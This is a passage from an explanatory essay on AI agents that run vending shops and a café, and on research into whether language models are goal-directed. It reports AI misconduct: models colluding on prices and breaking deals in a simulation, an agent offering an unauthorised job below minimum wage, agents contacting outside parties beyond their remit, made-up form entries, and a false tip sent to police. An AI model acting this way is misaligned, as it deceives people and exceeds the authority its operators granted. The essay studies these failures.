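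Andon found that reminding agents of the profit goal helped. The goal was already in their instructions, so more recent messages had probably outweighed it, as with the Auto-GPT agent that researched only shoelaces.

A model can also pursue profit too far. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models began to coordinate their prices in a simulated competition in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Agreeing on prices could raise profits, but it would generally be illegal between real companies. The objective "make a profit" doesn't specify whether the agent must obey the law, when the profit is due, or whether to count the cost of the model itself. The agent has to fill these gaps from its training, and models do so differently. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up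 birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to.

### Three meanings of "having a goal"

The statement that Claudius had the goal of making a profit could mean any of the following:

- *Someone told it the goal.* This was true throughout, because the instruction was part of its prompt.
- *It behaved as if it had the goal.* This was partly true. Claudius reordered popular products when they ran low, but it kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free, even after a customer pointed this out.
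- *Something inside the model represented the goal and guided its choices.* Neither of Anthropic's reports on the shop tests this.

The behaviour is hard to interpret because a shop can fail through lack of skill as well as lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

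$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]} .$$

Here $R$ is the score on a task, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if its score was low, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random.

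In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder would average several measurements of each block. To find $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers first had the model estimate one block's height as a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately.

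Suppose there are five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is $(16.5-15)/(17-15) = 0.75$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this and three other tasks. In the other three, a model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program changed a fifth of its actions at random or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Most models performed worse than their abilities allowed, especially at gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before going ahead. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really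 go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of its abilities.

The two most goal-directed models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the shop in its first month. So Claude could pursue a goal in its prompt quite fully when nothing competed with it. In the shop, it also had to deal with customers asking for discounts, which the block tasks didn't include. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, and they note that training may give a model other goals that conflict with it, such as being helpful or finishing quickly.

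The block experiments resemble one of the shop's problems. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without searching the web, though it had the tool to do so, much as the models skipped measurements they could have made. In the second phase, Anthropic prompted it to check before quoting, and the prices improved. Claudius then behaved more like an agent with a profit goal, but the checking procedure alone could explain the improvement.

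For this reason, good behaviour is limited evidence about what is inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that this evidence of alignment weakens as systems become more capable, because a system with a different objective may behave well when that is useful to it. To show that a model represents profit as a goal, researchers would need to find a pattern in its activations that tracks profit in many situations, then change the pattern and see whether the prices the model sets also change. The experiments that altered models' decisions about tool calls used a similar method, but a tool call is much easier to find than a goal.

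### Was Claudius playing a role?

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers another way to describe such behaviour, as role-play. If a model's context describes a helpful assistant, the model writes what such an assistant could plausibly write. On this view, the assistant character can have beliefs and goals as a character in a play does, but the model has none of its own.

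They add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. If a chatbot plays twenty questions and claims to be thinking of an object, it hasn't necessarily chosen one. If it generates its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, if Claudius sometimes granted a discount and sometimes refused it from exactly the same history, it would be misleading to say it had a settled pricing policy. Written notes can make an agent more consistent, because they record a choice that the model will read later.

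Role-play explains the blue blazer fairly well. The instructions described Claudius as the "owner" of a business with a "home office", and most business owners in its training data are human, and wear clothes and attend meetings. But the instructions also described it as a digital agent, and role-play doesn't explain why the confusion began on 31 March and ended a day later.

A more general weakness of the view is that it may not account for fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models before fine-tuning and said that its effect on their account was unclear. Claude remained eager to please when its model, tools and instructions changed, which suggests a trained habit more than a role assigned by the prompt. In the block experiments, models with the same instructions also differed in goal-directedness, and their ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, so the prompt cannot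 explain the differences. If each model has instead learned to play a slightly different assistant, then "role" means much the same as "trained habit".

Whether an agent is only playing a part also matters less once it has tools. Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is little comfort to a user who has sent real money to a real bank account. Claudius's customers could have made a similar complaint when it told them to pay into a Venmo account, although that account did not exist.

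### An environment wider than planned

The shop's environment included American law as well as a fridge, a checkout, a chat channel and some helpful staff. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

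Customers were a larger part of the agent's environment than the design suggested, because their messages could change how it understood the business. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in.

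An agent can also contact people who never agreed to take part. At another of Andon's machines, a customer who pretended to have a million dollars asked for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. Andon Labs reports that a human reviewer stopped it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, and Fortune reported, that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real Philadelphia police website during testing.

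Agents also make false assumptions about their environment. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. A list of the kitchen's equipment in Mona's context might have prevented the order, but someone would have had to foresee that the agent needed one.

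In San Francisco the environment includes employees. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring as well as stock and prices. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance rules it had written and forgotten. To guard against bad decisions about staff, Andon formally employs the shop's workers itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection.
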